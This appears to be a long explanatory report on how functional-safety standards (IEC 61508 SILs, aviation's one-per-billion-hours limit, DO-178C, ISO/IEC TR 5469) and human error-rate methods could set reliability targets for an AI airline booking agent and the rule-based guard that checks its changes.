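A seller who used the wrong scale could advertise the first guard as SIL 2 when it does not reach even SIL 1. The earlier budget of one severe failure in 100,000 requests is far looser still, and would require the guard to stop only nine in ten harmful proposals.

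The airline could use the low-demand scale if the agent made at most one harmful proposal a year, or one in 365,000 requests. More traffic could still put the guard back in high-demand mode.

These calculations also depend on the agent staying as safe as it is now. If a new version made harmful proposals ten times as often, the guard in the second row would let one through every ten years instead of every hundred. A cautious designer might assume that every request could produce a harmful proposal. The guard could then miss no more than one in 36 million of them if it is to let through only one every 100 years. A simple check that the passenger owns the ticket might be that reliable, but a check that needs judgement, such as whether the passenger meant to cancel, almost certainly would not be.

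A guard can also fail by blocking a good change. IEC 61508 classes this as a safe failure, like a gas valve closing for no reason, which stops production but hurts nobody. Such failures could still be the bigger practical problem for the airline. If the guard wrongly blocked 1% of good changes, it would turn away about ten passengers a day to stop one harmful change every ten days, and staff would soon want to loosen its rules.

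### A misjudgement and a stuck valve

A valve works until it sticks, and then it fails on every demand until someone repairs it. A rule-based guard can work perfectly on nearly all proposals but fail on one kind every time, from its first day in service. For example, if nobody wrote a rule for infant tickets and the guard approves changes that leave an infant without one, it misses every such proposal, whether they make up one in 3,650 harmful proposals or one in ten.

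Regular testing therefore does much less for the guard than for the valve. The guard will pass any test it passed last year, because its rules have not changed. The formula for PFDavg does not apply to this kind of failure. The airline would learn more from testing new kinds of proposal than from repeating the old tests more often.

PFH also differs for the guard because it rises with traffic, as the booking agent's hourly rate does, while a valve's failure rate depends largely on the valve itself. A guard near the upper limit of its PFH band could drop a safety integrity level in a busy month without any change to its code.

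The server that runs the guard can also break down. Engineers deal with such breakdowns through fail-safe design, in which a loss of power or signal leaves the equipment in a safe state. *Controls and Machine Protection Systems* (Carrone, 2016) describes this principle for particle accelerators. The airline could apply it by having the reservation system reject any change that the guard has not approved. This would not help if the guard wrongly approved a cancellation, because the guard would appear to be working normally.

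Carrone's example of a software failure is the first flight of the Ariane 5 rocket, in 1996. Its navigation software, reused from Ariane 4, tried to convert a number to a format too small to hold it. The backup navigation unit shut down, and the identical main unit shut down 72 milliseconds later for the same reason, although neither had a hardware fault.

### How software earns a level

The failure rates in the two scales apply only to random hardware failures, not to mistakes in software. For software, IEC 61508 uses the SIL to set how rigorous development must be. Its tables list techniques for each stage of development and grade how strongly the standard recommends each technique at each SIL.

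IEC 61508 highly recommends strongly typed programming languages, which let a compiler catch many mistakes, at every safety integrity level (SIL). It highly recommends automatic checks for error-prone code only at SIL 3 and SIL 4. Manufacturers turn these recommendations into detailed rules. Lundteigen describes the safety manual for an industrial controller from ABB, which forbids loops in safety programs written in one language and allows another language only up to SIL 2. ABB's programming tool prevents some programs that break these rules from reaching the controller.

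IEC 61508 grades a part's systematic capability from SC 1 to SC 4. The grade expresses how confident engineers can be that design mistakes will not stop the part from meeting a given SIL. A SIL 3 function therefore needs both hardware with a low enough calculated failure rate and software developed with methods suited to SC 3.

Nobody has to show that the software fails less than once in ten million hours. Carrone acknowledges that this is a weakness, because it may be impossible to prove that software achieved its SIL if nobody can derive a failure rate for it with confidence. The link between the prescribed methods and the numbers depends on expert judgement. Lundteigen defends having both the SIL and the numerical measures, because PFDavg and PFH leave out some types of failure and do not specify how to design software, while the SIL determines how much care each part of the work needs.

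A trained model cannot qualify for a level in this way without new methods. Developers can review the code that runs a language model much like any other program, but the model's behaviour comes mostly from billions of weights that nobody wrote. Lundteigen points out that the training data specify such a system only implicitly, so a reviewer has no precise requirements to check it against. Six Sigma avoids this difficulty because it measures only results, whereas a SIL depends on evidence about how the system was developed.

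The airline might instead rely on a long record of safe use. *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence* (Braband and Schäbe, 2020) puts the requirement for SIL 1 at 3 million hours without a failure, or about 340 years, and says this is hard to reach in practice. Many copies running at once would build up hours faster, but the record would apply only to that version of the model under similar conditions.

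### What the 2010 edition says about AI

The current edition of IEC 61508 dates from 2010 and barely mentions AI. A table in its software part lists "artificial intelligence – fault correction" as a technique and marks it "not recommended" for SIL 2 to SIL 4. *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, an engineer's blog post from Analog Devices, notes that the standard neither recommends the technique nor advises against it at SIL 1. A developer may still use a technique marked "not recommended" after justifying it to the assessor.

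People who work with the standard disagree about which uses of AI the entry covers. Lundteigen writes that the 2010 edition does not permit AI. Braband and Schäbe read the entry more narrowly. The accompanying explanation describes AI that predicts and corrects faults in a control system, and they argue that the objection was to a system that changes its behaviour unpredictably after a fault. That objection would not apply to a model that performs the intended function from the start.

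The narrower reading fits the wording better, but it does not help developers much. Sovrano and Masetti (2022), in *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act*, list the properties that AI is likely to endanger according to the standard: correctness against the specification, freedom from design faults, simplicity, predictable behaviour and a design that people can verify and test. Any safety software needs these properties, whatever the entry on fault correction covers.

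According to Sovrano and Masetti, standards for trains, machinery and process plants follow IEC 61508 on AI, while the car industry's ISO 26262 does not mention AI, which they interpret as permission to use it. The engineer at Analog Devices thought carmakers would in theory have to fall back on the advice in IEC 61508, but noticed that they already seemed to use AI widely.

In the 1980s many safety engineers objected to programmable controllers because software was harder to understand than electrical relays, faults could stay hidden in it for years, and it was too easy to change. They later came to accept the controllers, and IEC 61508 grew out of the effort to use them safely. This precedent gives some reason to expect that safety engineers will accept trained models too. But programmable controllers became acceptable in large part because restrictions kept their programs simple enough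 to review, and nobody has found an equivalent for large language models.

Until someone does, developers will need other kinds of evidence. *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), guidance from the IET, a British engineering institution, describes a gap in showing that AI meets conventional good practice and proposes filling it with alternative safety arguments. It adds that there are not yet any agreed norms for good safety practice with AI.

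### Newer guidance

The most detailed official guidance is ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report that India adopted unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). The report classifies AI by its role and by how well existing methods can deal with it. The right-hand column below applies the roles to the airline.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example at the airline |
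|---|---|---|
| A1 | Can make decisions within a safety function | A language model acts as the guard |
| A2 | Works within the safety system but does not make its decisions | A model looks for faults in the guard's server |
| B1, B2 | Helps only during development | A model writes or tests the guard's code |
| C | Has an indirect effect on a safety function | The booking agent's errors determine how often the guard must act |
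| D | Cannot affect a safety function | A separate model writes advertisements |

On the other axis, existing safety standards are sufficient for Class I technology, Class II needs additional methods, and nobody yet knows a sufficient set of methods for Class III. The report expects deep learning models to fall mostly into Class II or Class III. A language model that acted as the guard would probably combine usage level A1 with Class III, a combination for which the report has no solution. At usage level D the class does not matter, so developers have a strong reason to keep AI away from safety functions.

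The boundary between C and D can be hard to draw. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (2026) describes a model that warns operators how leaking hydrogen will spread, while a conventional system handles emergency shutdown independently. The paper assigns the model to level D. But if operators act on its predictions, the model could change how often the shutdown system has to act (the demand rate), which is the report's example of level C.

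The report also describes guards like the airline's. A non-AI supervisor can hold a model within safe limits, switch to a simpler backup or cut the power. The report warns that simple limits can restrict a model so much that it imitates the limiter and loses its advantage. For example, a booking guard that allowed only seat changes would be very safe, but the airline would have little need for a language model.

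A technical report provides information but sets no requirements, so ISO and IEC are preparing a successor, TS 22440, in three parts. ISO/IEC registered the part containing requirements as a project in May 2024. BSI's *New Work Item Proposal* describes a second part with guidance on AI inside safety functions and on conventional safety functions that protect against an AI system's errors. The third part gives examples, and the comment period for a draft of it closed on 11 April 2026, according to ISO/IEC. The October 2026 paper on hydrogen describes the specification as still under development.

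The final vote on the software part of IEC 61508's third edition closed on 13 November 2026, and IEC (2026) still listed it as in development. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date. Sovrano and Masetti predicted in 2022 that European law would lead to a harmonised or replacement standard by 2024.

The new edition does not appear to settle how a trained model could achieve a SIL. Its software part will have a separate guidance annex on data-driven systems and will distinguish more clearly between a function's required SIL and the systematic capability of its software. The published list of changes does not mention the entry on AI and fault correction. For the general part, IEC (2026) lists a clarification of how the scope treats AI, along with references to guidance outside the standard. Developers will therefore probably depend on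 TR 5469 and its successor for the details.

### Proposals for learned components

Braband and Schäbe, who work for Siemens and the certification company TÜV Rheinland, suggest assigning a SIL to a model by treating its errors as random and counting them toward the function's limit on dangerous hardware failures. Suppose the airline wants to use a language model as a SIL 1 guard. SIL 1 permits up to 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour, and the airline allots half of that to the model's misjudgements. At 36 harmful proposals a year, the model may miss about one in 830. A model like the judge assumed earlier, which misses one failure in ten, would miss about 80 times as many as allowed.

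The proposal gives developers a number they can test, but the rate, like the booking agent's overall success rate, depends on the mix of cases. The rate of one miss in 830 holds only while the harmful proposals resemble those in the test. TR 5469 accepts a similar statistical approach on the same condition. It also suggests including rare but severe events in the test data more often than they occur in practice, in proportion to their risk.

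Braband and Schäbe set other conditions that a commercial language model would struggle to meet. Developers must either classify all the training data correctly or calculate the probability of error accurately, and they must disclose the model to the assessor. Braband and Schäbe call their own worked example academic because it sorts objects into two groups by a single measurement whose distribution they assume they know.

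More recent proposals mostly come from the car industry, where ISO 26262 grades functions from ASIL A to ASIL D, the strictest. *Taming Silent Failures* (2025) suggests pairing an AI component that performs an ASIL D function with a simpler monitor that engineers can verify to a lower level, such as ASIL B. The monitor would detect failures and bring the car to a safe state. This resembles the airline's guard, but it relies too much on the AI component. Under ISO 26262, a monitor at ASIL B can share an ASIL D requirement only if the other component also reaches at least ASIL B. If nobody can verify the AI component to any ASIL, the monitor has to meet ASIL D by itself.

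*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) applies statistical methods to both learned and conventional components, with extra care for problems such as overfitting, in which a model fits its training data too closely. It criticises ISO/PAS 8800, the industry's guidance on AI, for assuming that engineers have already divided the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into error rates for each component. Engineers have not done this for cars that drive themselves but may ask the driver to take over. The airline's task is easier because it can decide how many wrongful cancellations to accept and count them directly.

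Work on language models is at an earlier stage. *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2026) tests several language models in a steering system and builds a safety argument around two ways they can fail dangerously. It finds that earlier experiments with language models in vehicle control lacked the detail that safety standards require. *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (2026) proposes measuring how often an agent takes unsafe actions, whether it waits for confirmation and whether people can interrupt it. It offers these measurements as possible evidence for a safety analysis but does not convert them into a SIL.

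In the meantime, the airline could still use a language model to catch harmful changes that no rule covers. The model could serve as a second check, able to block a change but not to approve one that the guard has rejected. TR 5469 places AI that clearly adds risk reduction, and whose failure is not critical, at usage level C. If the airline left the model out of its SIL calculation, a harmful change that the model missed would leave passengers no worse protected than they would be with the guard alone. False alarms would still count against the model, because every good change it blocked would leave another passenger waiting.

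## One catastrophic failure per billion flight hours

Aircraft designers cannot limit software to a secondary role, because computers move the control surfaces on a modern airliner. Regulators therefore ask manufacturers to show that a failure that could destroy an aircraft will almost certainly never happen to any aircraft of that type. The corresponding limit is one such failure per billion flight hours, or 10⁻⁹ per hour.

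### Where the billion comes from

The figure dates back to the 1960s, when British regulators were preparing to certify Concorde, a supersonic airliner. According to the US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the British estimated that severe accidents happened about once per million flight hours and that hazards in the aircraft's systems caused about a tenth of them. They concluded that a new aircraft's systems should cause no more than one severe accident per 10 million flight hours.

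Checking that total would have meant analysing every hazard on the aircraft together, which the regulators found impractical. They assumed instead that an aircraft has at most 100 catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share:

10⁻⁶ × 1/10 × 1/100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour.

A failure condition is an effect that one or more failures have on the aircraft or the people in it, such as the loss of all pitch control. *AMJ 25.1309*, an older European guidance text, says that the number of these conditions, 100, is assumed "arbitrarily".

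The limit therefore applies to one failure condition on one type of aircraft. A pump or a sensor may fail thousands of times as often if something else takes over. The aircraft as a whole may also fail more often, up to 10⁻⁷ per hour across all 100 conditions.

E. Lloyd and W. Tye explained the reasoning in their 1982 book *Systematic Safety*. In a passage quoted in *Difference between software reliability and astrology* (Ladkin, 2024), they imagine a fleet of 100 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year. At 10⁻⁷ catastrophic system failures per flight hour, the fleet would have one in about 33 years, which they considered close to "virtually never".

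Fleets have since grown. Ladkin puts the number of Boeing 787s in service at 1,115. If each flew 3,000 hours a year and all 100 conditions were at the limit, that fleet would average one catastrophe every three years. In the same mailing-list discussion, Koopman's *Difference between software reliability and astrology* (2024) suggests that 10⁻⁹ could easily be 10 to 100 times too permissive if the aim is that no aircraft of a type ever has such a failure.

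Accident records suggest that real systems fail much less often than the limit allows. The airlines' trade association, IATA, counted seven fatal accidents in about 40.6 million flights in 2024. If flights averaged two hours, that is one fatal accident per 12 million flight hours from all causes, including pilot error and weather. At the permitted rate of 10⁻⁷ per flight hour, system failures alone would have caused about eight catastrophic accidents that year.

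The FAA says that its numbers are not goals or expectations for accident rates. It has kept the Concorde values because manufacturers still achieve acceptable safety with them and its other rules. The International Federation of Airworthiness reports that the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) plans to apply the one-per-billion figure to electric air taxis that carry passengers over congested areas.

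### Severity classes

The FAA divides failure conditions into five classes by severity and permits each class to occur about 100 times less often than the one below it. The billion-hour limit applies to the most severe class.

| Class | Typical effect | Permitted frequency | Average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience to passengers | Any | No limit |
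| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew, some discomfort | Probable | 10⁻³ or less |
| Major | Significantly smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | Remote | 10⁻⁵ or less |
| Hazardous | A crew too overloaded to be relied on, or a few serious or fatal injuries | Extremely remote | 10⁻⁷ or less |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | Extremely improbable | 10⁻⁹ or less |

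EASA uses the same classes and probabilities. Its wording, as reproduced by the training company Sofema Aviation (2024), also defines "extremely improbable" as about 10⁻⁹ per flight hour or less. Because data on component failures are imprecise, the FAA lets a calculated probability exceed the two strictest limits by a factor of up to three. It requires no calculation for minor failure conditions.

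An average per flight hour could hide a danger that exists only briefly. If a failure matters only during landing, the FAA applies the limit to each flight, so the manufacturer can't spread the risk over hours of cruising. The booking agent's failure rate needs the same correction. Suppose cancellations make up 2% of its requests and account for all its severe failures. One severe failure in 10,000 requests is then one in 200 cancellations, a much more useful rate for deciding whether the agent should handle cancellations.

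### How a manufacturer meets the limit

No test programme could demonstrate a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour, since a billion hours is about 114,000 years. The rule quoted in the FAA's 1988 guidance, *AC 25.1309-1A*, requires manufacturers to show compliance "primarily by analysis".

The analysis starts with a functional hazard assessment. Engineers list what the aircraft and its systems do, ask what would happen if each function were lost or went wrong, and assign each failure condition to a class. This step depends on judgement, supported where necessary by simulator or flight tests. For hazardous and catastrophic conditions, they then usually draw a fault tree, which shows the combinations of smaller failures that could lead to the condition, and calculate the condition's probability from the failure rates of the parts.

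Suppose a catastrophe requires both a backup that has failed unnoticed and a later failure of the main system. In one of the FAA's examples, the backup may be out of order a thousandth of the time and the main system may fail once in a million hours:

10⁻³ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour.

If the backup fails once in 100,000 hours, mechanics would have to check it at least every 100 flight hours to keep the first number that low.

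Multiplying the two probabilities is valid only if the failures are independent, so engineers also look for common causes, such as a fire that reaches both systems, a shared power supply or the same mistake in both designs. If nobody can show that a set of failures is independent, the FAA treats the set as a single failure.

This definition matters because no single failure is allowed to cause a catastrophe, however improbable that failure is. Designers must assume that any one part will fail on any flight. The FAA exempts failures that any experienced person would agree simply will not happen, but it does not let manufacturers use a probability to argue for an exemption. The rule against single failures is also older than the numerical limit. The original Concorde standard set no such limit for an individual catastrophic condition because it relied on the rule instead.

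### Software levels

A fault tree contains failure rates for sensors and pumps but none for software. The FAA accepts a standard called DO-178C, which assigns software a level from A to E according to the worst failure condition it could contribute to. Each level has a list of objectives the developer must meet. DO-178C warns that a level does not imply a failure rate and that engineers cannot use the level as one in a safety calculation.

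| Level | Worst failure condition | Objectives | Code that the tests must exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | Every statement, every outcome of each decision, and each condition within a decision |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | Every statement and every outcome of each decision |
| C | Major | 62 | Every statement |
| D | Minor | 26 | No requirement |
| E | No safety effect | 0 | No requirement |

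The objectives cover requirements, design, code and tests. For example, developers must show that the requirements are accurate and consistent, that each part of the code serves a requirement, and that tests check every requirement. At Level A, someone who did not do the work must confirm that it meets 30 of the objectives. Level A has only two more objectives than Level B, although the permitted probability of failure is 100 times lower. As in IEC 61508, the link between the required methods and the probability is a matter of judgement.

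Suppose the airline's guard allows a cancellation only if the ticket belongs to the passenger and the passenger has confirmed the change. Under the strictest coverage requirement, Level A testing would need at least three cases: one in which both conditions hold, one in which only the ownership check fails, and one in which only the confirmation is missing. Together they show that each condition can change the decision on its own.

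This kind of testing reveals almost nothing about a language model. The program that runs the model performs much the same multiplications for every request, so a handful of requests could execute nearly every statement in its code without showing whether the agent handles infant tickets correctly.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. On both flights a program called MCAS repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down. MCAS was meant to act when the nose was too high. The aircraft had two sensors that measured the angle of the oncoming air, but MCAS used only one of them on any given flight, and on both accident flights that sensor gave a false reading.

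Boeing's hazard assessment had classed an unintended activation of MCAS in normal flight as major. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found in 2019 that Boeing had based this classification on the assumption that pilots would recognise the problem as a runaway stabiliser, a familiar fault, and counteract it quickly. In its simulator tests, Boeing moved the stabiliser as MCAS would have but did not simulate the faulty sensor. On the accident flights, the sensor's false reading also set off a stall warning and alerts about speed and altitude, so the pilots faced a much more confusing situation than Boeing had tested.

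A simplified calculation shows how much depended on the classification. Assume that the sensor fails once in 100,000 flight hours, or 10⁻⁵ per hour. If the failure condition is classified as major, it is allowed to occur that often and to result from a single failure, so the design passes. If it is classified as catastrophic, the same sensor fails 10,000 times too often, and the design also breaks the rule against single failures.

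The other weak point in the calculation is the assumption about the pilots. The FAA considers it unfeasible to quantify crew errors. If a warning is recognisable and the response does not overload the crew, engineers may assume that the pilots will respond correctly, which amounts to giving them a failure probability of zero. With the sensor assumed here, pilots would have to mishandle no more than one activation in 10,000 to keep catastrophes within 10⁻⁹ per hour. EASA's *CS 25.1301 Function and installation* notes that even well-trained, alert crews make errors, and that accident analyses have found crew performance to be a significant factor in most large-aeroplane accidents.

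After the first crash, an FAA analysis estimated that the MAX fleet would have about 15 fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody fixed the problem. The FAA reminded pilots of the procedure and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software, but the second crash happened before the new version was ready. The version that the FAA approved in November 2020 compares both sensors and does not act if they disagree. Congress also changed the law, and in response the FAA's 2024 guidance emphasizes documenting failure modes and pilot response times more than before.

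An airline could easily make the same mistake by classing its booking agent's wrong changes as minor because the passenger has to confirm every booking. But if the agent misreads "Tuesday" as "Thursday" and writes the summary that the passenger confirms, the summary may hide the error. A test in which staff look for planted errors would overstate how many a hurried passenger would notice.

### Certification of machine learning in late 2026

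Regulators are still working out how to certify systems whose behaviour comes from training. EASA (2026) sorts them into four levels by the human user's role, from Level 0, where AI processes information in the background, to Level 3, where it may operate with little or no human intervention. A booking agent that acts while staff supervise it would be at Level 2. EASA warns that putting a person "in the loop" is not enough. It wants authorities to ask whether the person's expected role is realistic in abnormal as well as normal situations, a question that would also have improved Boeing's assessment.

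EASA develops its ideas in non-binding concept papers. Its 2024 paper gives guidance for machine learning at Levels 1 and 2, but only for models that stop learning before approval. In June 2026, it released a draft of the next paper (EASA, 2026), which adds Level 3, as well as symbolic AI (systems that reason from explicit rules and knowledge) and reinforcement learning (systems that learn by trial and error). Comments closed on 12 August.

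*When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post on the draft's opening chapters, reports that the draft covers large language models but strictly limits how critical their function may be. According to the post, EASA accepts that nobody can verify every behaviour of a learned system. Developers would instead define the conditions in which the system may operate and show that it performs well within them. This definition would partly replace the link between requirements and code. Developers could also meet an assurance level one step lower than otherwise required if the system clearly made flying safer overall, but never for the most catastrophic failure conditions.

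The rules are less advanced. In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, in response to the EU's AI Act. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* describes them as a generic framework that a second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply to particular areas of aviation. The first proposal covers supervised and unsupervised learning and leaves generative AI, including language models, for later. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that EASA was still moving towards those requirements as of September. EASA's conference paper that month listed language models among the emerging technologies to discuss.

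The US FAA published a roadmap for AI safety assurance in 2024. It separates "learned" AI, which stays fixed once it is in use, from "learning" AI, which continues to change. It recommends introducing AI gradually, starting with lower-risk uses, but contains no certification requirements. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), which covers research that ended in 2024, still finds uncertainty about how to certify machine learning with confidence for uses such as collision avoidance.

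Manufacturers are also waiting for a joint standard on machine learning from two industry bodies, SAE International in the United States (as ARP6983) and EUROCAE in Europe (as ED-324). In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) expected to publish it in June 2026. The working group's page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, later listed it as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026. A separate document on what the standard would need for reinforcement learning is due in June 2027.

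None of these documents yet gives a manufacturer binding requirements for certifying a language model or a system that keeps learning in service. The distinction between learned and learning systems is less clear for agents than for a vision model in a cockpit. If the booking agent saves notes from past conversations and reads them later, its behaviour can change every day even though its weights stay the same, so an assessor would have good reason to treat it as a learning system.

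### What an agent developer could borrow

Severity classes are the easiest part of the system to reuse. The airline already has a separate budget for severe failures, and it could divide ordinary failures into minor and major. The table starts from the earlier budget of one severe failure in 100,000 requests and relaxes it 100-fold for each step down in severity, as aviation does. The split of the agent's 50 daily failures is assumed.

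| Class | Example | Failures per day | Current rate | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | The agent forgets a seat preference | 40 | 1 in 25 | 1 in 10 |
| Major | The agent books a wrong date, and staff can still correct it | 9.9 | About 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Severe | The agent cancels the wrong ticket on a full flight | 0.1 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |

The agent meets the limit for minor failures but exceeds the other two limits by a factor of ten. The airline might want fewer minor failures for commercial reasons, but it should reduce the wrong dates and cancellations first.

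The warning from the 737 MAX applies to the middle row of the table, because a wrong date is a major failure only if someone notices it in time. If one in ten wrong dates goes unnoticed until the passenger reaches the airport and finds the right flight full, the agent causes about one additional severe failure a day, and its true rate of severe failures is roughly 11 times the one in the table. The airline should therefore measure how often people catch these errors before relying on them.

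The British method of dividing a total is also useful. The airline could list the ways its agent might cause severe harm, such as cancelling another passenger's ticket or cancelling an old flight before securing a seat on the new one. If it finds ten, each could have a limit of one in a million requests. This helps most with failures that ordinary software can prevent, because the airline can analyse them separately and focus its testing on the rest. The list would probably be less complete than an aircraft's, since passengers can ask for almost anything.

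The rule against single failures may be even more valuable, because an airline can apply it without knowing any failure rate. The airline would assume that the model will eventually attempt the worst possible action, then check whether anything else would stop it from affecting the passenger. An agent with direct access to the cancellation function fails this test whether it has one severe failure in 10,000 requests or one in a billion.

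When the risk is that the agent cancels someone else's ticket, a guard that checks who owns the ticket passes the test. A second copy of the same model would pass only if the airline could show that the two copies make their mistakes independently. For the passenger with two bookings, ordinary software could write the confirmation message directly from the pending change in the reservation system. The passenger would then see which booking is about to be cancelled, even if the agent had misunderstood the request.

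## Human error rates as the standard for an agent that replaces a person

An aircraft's software has to meet a development standard, while its pilots have to pass exams and log flying hours. In *Estimating the Brittleness of AI*, Lohn (2020) asks which of these approaches suits an AI that does an operator's job. Regulators license operators by testing them, requiring supervised experience and checking that they remain fit to work. A driver, for example, takes a written and a practical test and can lose the licence for driving badly.

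Lohn favoured treating AI as software, at least for the near future, partly because regulators designed licensing for people and it is hard to apply to anything else. His main reason was that copies of one AI system can all fail together, whereas human operators vary and are unlikely to all fail in the same way. Developers can also study that one system closely, while testing every human operator in depth would be impractical.

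The standard depends heavily on whether an agent is treated as a component or as an operator. Lohn calculates that an image classifier that processes ten pictures a second would need an accuracy of 99.999997% to reach one failure in 1,000 hours, the loosest limit in aviation. The best classifiers of 2020 were far below that, although they already outperformed people on a standard test. People can work in critical systems despite their mistakes because engineers have spent a century designing those systems around human error. An airline that treated its booking agent as an operator might require only that the agent make fewer mistakes than the staff it replaces.

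### How engineers estimate human error

Human reliability analysis estimates how likely a person is to get a task wrong, so that engineers can include people in the same calculations as pumps and valves. This human error probability is measured per task. Kelly and Boring (2009), in *Human Reliability Analysis (HRA)*, a course for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, put ordinary performance at one error in 100 to 1,000 tasks, exceptionally good performance at one in 10,000 to 100,000, and poor performance at one in ten or worse. They add that people are much less reliable than typical hardware, and that regulators who want lower figures are being unrealistic.

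The most widely used method has been THERP, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction, which Swain and Guttmann (1980) set out in *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications*. An analyst divides a task into small steps, looks up an error probability for each one, and multiplies that probability by up to ten to allow for stress, the type of task and the person's experience. The tables draw on expert judgement and on data from reactor control rooms, bomb-building and chemical processing.

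THERP also adjusts for dependence between steps. In an example from Kelly and Boring's course, an operator fails to close one valve with probability 0.01 and a second with probability 0.5, so both stay open with probability 0.005. The second probability is presumably higher because someone who misses one valve is likely to miss the next for the same reason. If the failures were independent and each had a probability of 0.01, the probability of both valves staying open would be 50 times lower.

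HEART, the Human Error Assessment and Reduction Technique, is quicker. Bell and Holroyd (2009), in *Review of human reliability assessment methods*, describe how an analyst chooses one of nine general types of task, each with a base probability, and then decides which of 38 conditions make errors more likely. Each condition has a maximum multiplier. According to Bell and Williams (2016), in *Consolidation of the HEART Human Reliability Assessment Principles*, this is about 17 for an unfamiliar task, 11 for time pressure, 4 for distraction, 2 for severe stress and 1.4 for boredom. The formula is

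human error probability = base × [1 + (m₁ − 1)a₁] × [1 + (m₂ − 1)a₂] × …

Here m is a condition's maximum multiplier and a is the share of its full effect (from 0 to 1) that the analyst thinks applies. If the result exceeds 1, the analyst records it as 1.

Suppose an airline clerk changes a booking by following a procedure with some checking. HEART gives this type of task a base error probability of 0.003. Now suppose a storm grounds the day's flights, so the clerk has to hurry, colleagues keep interrupting, and some of the rebooking rules are new. The shares in the table are assumptions.

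| Condition | Maximum multiplier | Share that applies | Resulting factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time pressure | 11 | 0.2 | 3.0 |
| Distraction | 4 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Unfamiliar task | 17 | 0.1 | 2.6 |

The clerk's probability of error is therefore

0.003 × 3.0 × 2.5 × 2.6 ≈ 0.059,

or about one booking in 17, compared with one in 333 on a quiet day. A second analyst who put time pressure at 0.5 and unfamiliarity at 0.3 would get 0.26.

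How the analyst defines the task matters just as much. If the 0.003 applies to a whole request, the booking agent, which gets 5% of requests wrong, errs about 17 times as often as the clerk on a quiet day. If it applies to each of 20 actions in a request and the clerk corrects nothing, the clerk gets 1 − 0.997²⁰, or 5.8%, of requests wrong, slightly more than the agent. Bell and Holroyd count the lack of guidance on how finely to divide a task as one of HEART's weaknesses. An analyst could also classify applying fare rules as a complex task that needs a high level of comprehension and skill. HPOG's *Human reliability analysis*, a briefing note for the oil and gas industry, gives such tasks a base error probability of 0.16.

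### How well the estimates match real performance

Bell and Holroyd describe a 1997 validation study in which 30 practitioners each assessed 30 tasks with known error rates. Ten used THERP, ten used HEART and ten used a third method. Estimates from all three correlated significantly with the known rates, and no method was clearly best. The study also found room for practitioners to apply all three more consistently.

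A later test was less encouraging. In the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *The International HRA Empirical Study* (2014), 13 teams of analysts predicted how 14 crews of reactor operators would handle simulated accidents. One task was to identify and isolate a ruptured steam generator. All 14 crews did so in the standard version, but seven did not when some of the radiation readings also failed.

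The teams' predictions for the same task varied widely, and some were far too optimistic about the hardest tasks. No method consistently erred in one direction, so adding a standard safety margin would not fix the problem. A follow-up study in a US simulator, which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission also supported, had largely similar results. *Model, Method, and Data Issues in Human Reliability Analysis (HRA)* reports a spread of nearly three orders of magnitude in calculated and experimental results.

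The evidence for individual multipliers is also uneven. Bell and Williams searched about 25,000 papers and other sources and found 180 papers with usable data. They kept 32 of the 38 multipliers, some because new evidence supported them and others because no published evidence contradicted them. For stress, the studies they cite found multipliers from 1.02 to 2.2.

These methods are still useful for finding the conditions in which people are most likely to fail. But with errors this large, an airline shouldn't use a HEART estimate as the standard its agent has to beat. It would do better to measure how often its own staff make mistakes.

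### Credit for answering an alarm

Process-safety engineers avoid some of this uncertainty by using a conservative figure. When a plant relies on an operator to respond to an alarm, they usually assume that the operator fails on at least one alarm in ten, so the response makes an accident at most ten times less likely. IEC 61511, the process industry's version of IEC 61508, sets the same limit for protection that depends on the ordinary control system, which often raises the alarm and may also have caused the problem.

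The operator has to notice the alarm, work out what is wrong and act in time, perhaps while other alarms are sounding. SPAR-H, a simplified method that Kelly and Boring describe, starts with a probability of 0.01 for a wrong diagnosis and multiplies it by ten if there is barely enough time, which gives the usual assumption of 0.1. With extra time the probability would be 0.001, but a plant's designers cannot assume operators will always have extra time. A failure probability of 0.1 reduces risk only tenfold, which is the bottom of the range for SIL 1.

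If airline staff reviewed every cancellation that the booking agent's guard flagged as suspicious, and the guard flagged every harmful one, the same credit would reduce severe failures from one in 10,000 requests to one in 100,000, which would just meet the airline's earlier target. A language model that replaced the reviewers would earn equal credit only if it caught nine in ten harmful cancellations and its mistakes were independent of the booking agent's.

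### Driverless cars and human drivers

Driverless taxis are a useful precedent because engineers have compared a machine-learning system with people doing the same job in the same cities. By the end of June 2026, cars from Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, had travelled 271.3 million miles without a human driver. The table shows the company's own comparison, which counts crashes regardless of fault.

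| Outcome | Waymo, crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |

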